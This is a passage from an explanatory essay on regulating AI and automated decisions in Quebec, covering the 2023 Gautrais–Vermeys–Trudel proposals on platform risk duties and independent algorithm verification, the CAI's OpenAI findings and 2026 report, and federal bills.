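OpenAI disagreed with the findings but made several commitments. Within three months, by August 2026, it was to explain its training sources more clearly and warn people without accounts, before their first message, that it might use their chats for training. Within six months, by November 2026, it was to make data exports easier to read, show that it had controls on old datasets and test a safeguard for the children of public figures. It also promised quarterly progress reports. The CAI had recommended switching off training on chats by default, but the listed commitments do not include this. The CAI issued recommendations rather than orders, but reserved the right to make orders later.

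By the time the regulators reported, OpenAI had retired both models. It told them that it now uses a tool to mask names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training. If the tool works well, it considerably reduces the privacy risk and leaves a privacy regulator with fewer grounds to object. Masking doesn't change where the text came from or who earns money from it. In February 2026, investors valued OpenAI at US$730 billion, before adding US$110 billion. None of the seven issues in the investigation concerned what the people who wrote the training data should receive.

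## What Trudel and his co-authors would add to Law 25

Making mass data a collective resource would require a new legal category. The proposals Trudel signed with fellow professors Vincent Gautrais and Nicolas Vermeys in November 2023 are more modest, and the legislature could adopt most of them by amending an existing statute, the IT Framework Act. They would add a second set of rules alongside the privacy laws.

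In their summary, Gautrais and colleagues say Quebec should ask whether the spread of automated decisions requires rules beyond Law 25 and section 35 of the IT Framework Act. Later, they go further and write that automation calls for a stronger legal framework.

### What section 35 covers

Section 35 applies when a business offers a product or service through a "preprogrammed document", such as an online order form that completes a sale without an employee. The business must give customers instructions for reporting a mistake promptly, or a way to prevent or correct it. It must also enable them to avoid receiving something they don't want or wouldn't have received without the mistake, or to return or destroy it. Otherwise, the business may be unable to rely on the communication or may lose the sale.

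Someone who types 11 instead of 1 when ordering a lamp can use section 35, but it does little for someone whose loan application a program has refused, because there is no transaction to cancel and it doesn't require reasons. Gautrais and colleagues therefore call its scope very limited.

### Adding "processing" to the Act

The IT Framework Act regulates documents throughout their life cycle, with rules on transferring, keeping, consulting and communicating them. None of these operations describes what AI does with documents, which Gautrais and colleagues call making the data talk. In practice, this means combining many records to learn something that no single record contains. Their Proposal 1 would add "processing" (*traitement*) as an operation with its own rules.

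In European privacy law, "processing" covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data. Quebec's privacy laws rarely use the word and instead distinguish collection, use, communication and retention. The professors therefore think they can give the word the meaning they want.

The change could matter a good deal because the IT Framework Act governs documents whether or not they concern an identifiable person. Rules on processing could therefore cover anonymised purchase records, or a prediction about a whole postal code, which privacy law largely doesn't regulate. But Proposal 1 only invites the legislature to consider such rules, without specifying what they would require. The proposals on platforms and algorithms cover that.

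### Platforms that must look for their own risks

Under section 22 of the IT Framework Act, a company that hosts other people's documents generally becomes liable only once it knows that someone is using them for illegal activity. Gautrais and colleagues would keep this rule but clarify what counts as knowledge. They would also add a stricter regime for platforms, which control their users' data from the start and do much more than store files (Proposal 12).

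Proposal 14 would set each platform's duties according to the risk it creates, its size and its ability to act. The professors would expect more of platforms aimed at children, for example, and still more of those that carry intimate images shared without consent. Proposal 15 would make platforms look for risks themselves and show that they are taking reasonable steps to manage them.

Suppose a platform shows job advertisements, and its software learns to show truck-driving jobs mostly to men. Under these proposals, the platform would have to consider that risk at the start and take precautions. It would then monitor who saw the advertisements and report to a regulator, which could approve the precautions or order more. The public could read the assessment and comment on it, and the platform would have to revise it after any significant change to the service.

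The example resembles *Beaulieu c. Facebook*, a real class action over the targeting of job and housing advertisements. In that case, Quebec's Court of Appeal accepted in 2022 that courts must take account of hidden and systemic discrimination that its alleged victims may not know about. Law 25's notice would be of little use to those victims, because a woman isn't told when she hasn't been shown an advertisement.

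Gautrais and colleagues also warn that their own proposal could lead to arbitrary exclusions, because a platform that must reduce risk may find it easiest to remove lawful content or ban whole activities. They don't say how a regulator would detect these exclusions, which is a problem because people rarely notice when content has disappeared.

Proposal 13 would protect users' "freedom of attention", meaning their freedom from techniques that manipulate what they notice. Trudel (2023) was already making this case alone in *Protéger l'activité expressive ET la liberté d'attention*, a talk from that autumn. He asked whether the law adequately protects attention as well as expression, now that targeting can bypass people's defences. The joint proposals on platforms and algorithms do not include his idea of treating mass data as a collective resource.

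### Independent verification of algorithms

Proposal 16 calls for independent verification of technical processes, starting with those that use algorithms, because a platform's assessment of its own risks is of little use if nobody can check it. The professors call this algorithmic accountability (*imputabilité algorithmique*). Those who use an algorithm must guarantee that it respects the law and fundamental rights, and someone else must be able to verify this in a way that is transparent to the public.

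The OpenAI investigation shows why access matters, since the regulators had to reach their findings without inspecting the company's systems.

The proposal differs from Law 25 in who examines what, and when.

| | Law 25's rule on automated decisions | The 2023 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What comes under examination | One decision about one person | The system and its effects on everyone |
| When | After the decision, if the person asks | From the first risk assessment onward |
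| Who examines it | The person affected, then an employee | An independent verifier and a regulator |
| What they can find | A mistake in the file or a poor reason | A pattern across thousands of cases |
| Likely result | A correction, perhaps a new decision | A change to the system |

The program that refused Nadia's loan might also refuse people from her district twice as often as people elsewhere with the same income and debts. Even if her notice and the reasons for her refusal were accurate, she couldn't discover this, because she can see only her own file. A verifier with access to 50,000 applications could find it in an afternoon, but might never notice that the late payment in Nadia's file belonged to somebody else with her name. Verification would work better as an addition to Nadia's rights than as a replacement for them, because each finds errors that the other misses.

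Law 25 requires one analysis in advance, the privacy impact assessment, but the organisation carries it out itself and no independent expert has to confirm the result.

Proposal 16 also may not apply to Nadia's lender. The professors write broadly about everyone who uses algorithms, but the proposal supports the risk-management duties in Proposals 14 and 15, which apply to intermediaries such as platforms. A lender that scores its own applicants isn't an intermediary. To cover it, the legislature would have to extend the duty or rely on the financial regulator. This gap is serious because decisions about loans, jobs and benefits are the standard examples of automated decisions.

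### The comparison with drug approval

Many people think it unrealistic to demand that companies make their algorithms transparent. Gautrais and colleagues report that some prefer to borrow from the regulation of medicines, where a manufacturer must validate a drug's effects, effectiveness and unforeseen consequences. Under this model, companies would have to share information about how their algorithms work, and public authorities would have real power to impose tests. The professors present the model with some sympathy, but attribute it to others and do not include it among their numbered proposals.

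The comparison works well in several respects. A patient can't tell from one pill whether a drug causes strokes in one person out of 2,000, just as Nadia can't tell from one refusal whether a program is biased. In both cases, someone has to study a large group. The manufacturer also knows far more than the public, and a regulator can examine confidential information without publishing it, which partly answers the objection that transparency would expose companies' trade secrets.

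Some algorithms already come under rules of this kind. Déclaration de Montréal (2023), the initiative behind a set of ethical principles for AI, explains that Health Canada licenses medical devices and sets stricter requirements for those that pose greater risks to health. An algorithm can be part of such a device, so a program that helps diagnose a tumour may need approval before anyone uses it, unlike one that decides who gets an apartment.

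The comparison with drug approval is weaker because software is less uniform than a drug. A drug's composition stays the same from one batch to the next, but a company can retrain its software overnight, and two lenders can use the same model with different minimum scores. A regulator that has approved one version may know little about the next. The continuous monitoring in Proposal 15 suits software better than a single decision before launch.

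Success is also harder to define. Doctors broadly agree that a blood-pressure drug should lower blood pressure without doing serious harm, but people disagree about what a fair lending program should do. It might approve equal shares of two groups or make equally accurate predictions for each, but it often can't meet both standards if the groups' repayment rates differ. A verifier can't settle this by testing, so a legislature or regulator has to choose the standard first.

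Such standards were lacking when the professors wrote. They quote the AI Now Institute, an American research group, which observed in April 2023 that companies were selling audits "despite no clarity on the standards and methodologies for algorithmic auditing". Without agreed standards, a company could hire the auditor with the easiest test and advertise the result.

Prior approval would also change legal practice. Gautrais and colleagues contrast Europe, where a public or semi-public body often checks a business in advance, with North America, where a judge usually assesses its conduct afterwards. Smith and Desrochers want to go further than the professors. According to Université Laval's summary of their 2020 article, they call for a specialised federal agency that could block or restrict algorithms to make sure they are safe for the public.

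### Who would do the checking

Proposal 10 would create a body to check that certain AI systems meet minimum conditions for deployment. Of the numbered proposals, this one comes closest to drug approval. The body could be a network of regulators that includes public agencies and civil society groups.

Sector regulators would continue to handle the issues they know best. Transport law would cover self-driving cars, and consumer protection authorities would oversee advertising to consumers, online or elsewhere. The professors themselves cite medicines here, because drug regulators already work through networks of agencies and laboratories. Mignault and Rousseau make a similar case for finance. They want existing regulators to help write the rules on AI and supervise its use, because a framework for all sectors can miss features particular to banking.

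For the general questions, Gautrais and colleagues suggest the Harmonisation Committee, which the IT Framework Act created in 2001. The committee was one of several ways the Act gave the government to keep the law up to date, and the professors write that very little came of them in 20 years. The legislature broadened the committee's role in 2021, but its work overlaps with that of another committee under the Act that created Quebec's cybersecurity ministry. The Harmonisation Committee would need money, staff and a clearer mandate before it could verify anything.

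A network also needs a rule for disagreements, which Proposal 10 doesn't provide. If the privacy regulator objects to a lending program that the financial regulator has accepted, the lender has to know whose view prevails. But the network has a practical advantage for a small jurisdiction. If Quebec imposed duties similar to Europe's on large platforms, its regulators could work with their European counterparts and benefit from measures the platforms had already taken there.

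Proposal 11 would give the authorities the tools to look for illegal activity on platforms without waiting for complaints "that may never come". Consumer and child-protection groups could help with the monitoring. The CAI can already investigate on its own initiative, so in privacy matters it is limited more by its resources than by its legal powers.

### A new AI law, or better use of the old ones

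The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises the provincial government, recommended in January 2024 that Quebec adopt a framework law for AI. Such a law could set common principles for every sector and cover systems that use no personal information. Gautrais and colleagues prefer laws that don't single out a technology, because these tend to stay relevant longer. They consider the IT Framework Act a suitable place for general rules on AI, with special rules only for subjects that need them, such as self-driving cars or AI in schools.

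The two approaches overlap more than they appear to. A framework law would still need sector regulators to apply it, and an IT Framework Act amended to include rules on processing, risk and verification would do much of what a framework law would do. One practical argument for a separate law is that few people outside the legal profession have heard of the IT Framework Act, and businesses would find their duties more easily in a law with AI in its title.

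A witness before a House of Commons committee argued in 2025 that Parliament should assess existing laws for gaps before writing new ones. This sensible advice supports part of the professors' programme. Quebec's human rights charter already prohibits discrimination in hiring and housing, so a new law against discriminatory algorithms might add little, but there is often no way to discover the discrimination. A review would probably show that the rules are mostly adequate but that the powers of inspection are not.

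The worry about innovation is also reasonable. A large platform can pay for lawyers and auditors, while a company of six people may give up on a useful product. Gautrais and colleagues acknowledge that small businesses often can't write the required policies themselves, and they suggest that a public body produce or endorse model policies. They also discuss regulatory sandboxes, in which a business temporarily tries out a product or process under adapted rules and a regulator's supervision. They think sandboxes can balance protection and innovation if clear rules set who may take part and how openly the experiment runs.

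Proportionate duties should keep costs down for most small firms, but a firm's size is a poor guide to the risk it poses. A start-up with six employees may sell a program that screens tenants for half the landlords in Montreal. Proposal 14 takes account of risk as well as size, and risk should count for more with companies like this one.

### The regulator's 2026 report

In its 2026 five-year report, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) came close to several of these positions. It doubts that individual control can protect privacy satisfactorily in the digital world, for reasons Trudel would recognise, including that inferences are unpredictable, that people have no direct dealings with many of the organisations that use their data, and that privacy has a collective side. This doubt is notable because the CAI called consent a central element of the Act in the OpenAI case. The two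 statements are compatible, since the CAI has to apply the current law even while it asks for improvements.

It recommends that organisations add an algorithmic impact analysis to the privacy impact assessment whenever an AI system is meant to make automated decisions about people. It also recommends that the assessment cover people's other rights and freedoms as well as their privacy. These changes would restore much of what it proposed in 2020, but they are weaker than Proposal 16 because the organisation would still assess itself.

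In 2020, the CAI had also asked for "exclusively" to be deleted from the rule on automated decisions, but none of the recommendations in the report's privacy chapter would do this. The recommendation on impact analysis does leave out the word. If the legislature adopted it as written, an organisation might have to analyse a program even when an employee makes the final decision.

Other recommendations would have the law expressly treat inferences from profiling as personal information, and inferring something about a person as a form of collection. An app that deduces from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant would then have to inform her. It is unclear whether the current wording requires this.

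For the public sector, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) wants a law or regulation to specify what public bodies must publish about each AI system they plan or use. It also wants a central register of algorithms. It suggests that the publication requirements could go in the regulation on proactive disclosure. That regulation now covers only 7% of the public bodies under the Access Act, so the change would achieve little unless the government also extended the regulation to all of them, as the CAI recommends.

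The CAI ends with its boldest ideas, which it proposes as subjects for a broad public debate. They are collective management of personal information, duties for parties with dominant power, and controls on technologies before they reach the public, with product-safety law as a source of inspiration. These ideas come close to Trudel's argument about mass data and to the comparison with medicines, but the CAI has not drafted a law.

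According to the CAI's report, procedural safeguards such as notices, documents and assessments tend to legitimise an organisation's conduct more than they limit it. A risky practice can continue as long as the paperwork is in order, while a harmless one creates needless work. This criticism also applies to the professors' proposals, because platforms could complete the risk assessments in Proposal 15 and carry on with risky practices. To prevent this, the regulator would have to use its power to order changes, and the legislature might have to ban some practices, which the CAI also suggests considering.

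Gautrais and colleagues and the CAI agree on one smaller reform, which is to move the biometric rules from the IT Framework Act into the privacy laws. Businesses would at least no longer have to look for a privacy duty in a statute about documents.

### Federal reform

Federal law governs privacy in Quebec's federally regulated businesses, such as banks and telephone companies. When the professors wrote in 2023, Parliament was studying Bill C-27, which combined a new private-sector privacy law with a law on AI. They found the bill vague, especially on AI, because it left so much to later regulations. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

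Ottawa has since resumed work on privacy reform. According to Droit-inc's *Réformes majeures aux lois fédérales régissant la protection de la vie privée* (2026), an article by two lawyers, the government launched a national AI strategy called "L'IA pour tous" (AI for all), then introduced a series of bills on privacy and online services. In the strategy, the government promises modernised laws, more transparency about AI, and a safety regime for users of social media and chatbots.

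The federal government tabled Bill C-34, on safer social media, on 10 June 2026. It would enact two laws, one on digital safety and one on a Canadian digital safety commission. Its aims include protecting children's physical and mental health and reducing people's exposure to harmful content online. The bill overlaps with the platform duties in Proposals 14 and 15, so if it passes, Quebec would have to fit any rules of its own around the federal ones. As of late July 2026, neither C-34 nor the privacy reform had received royal assent.
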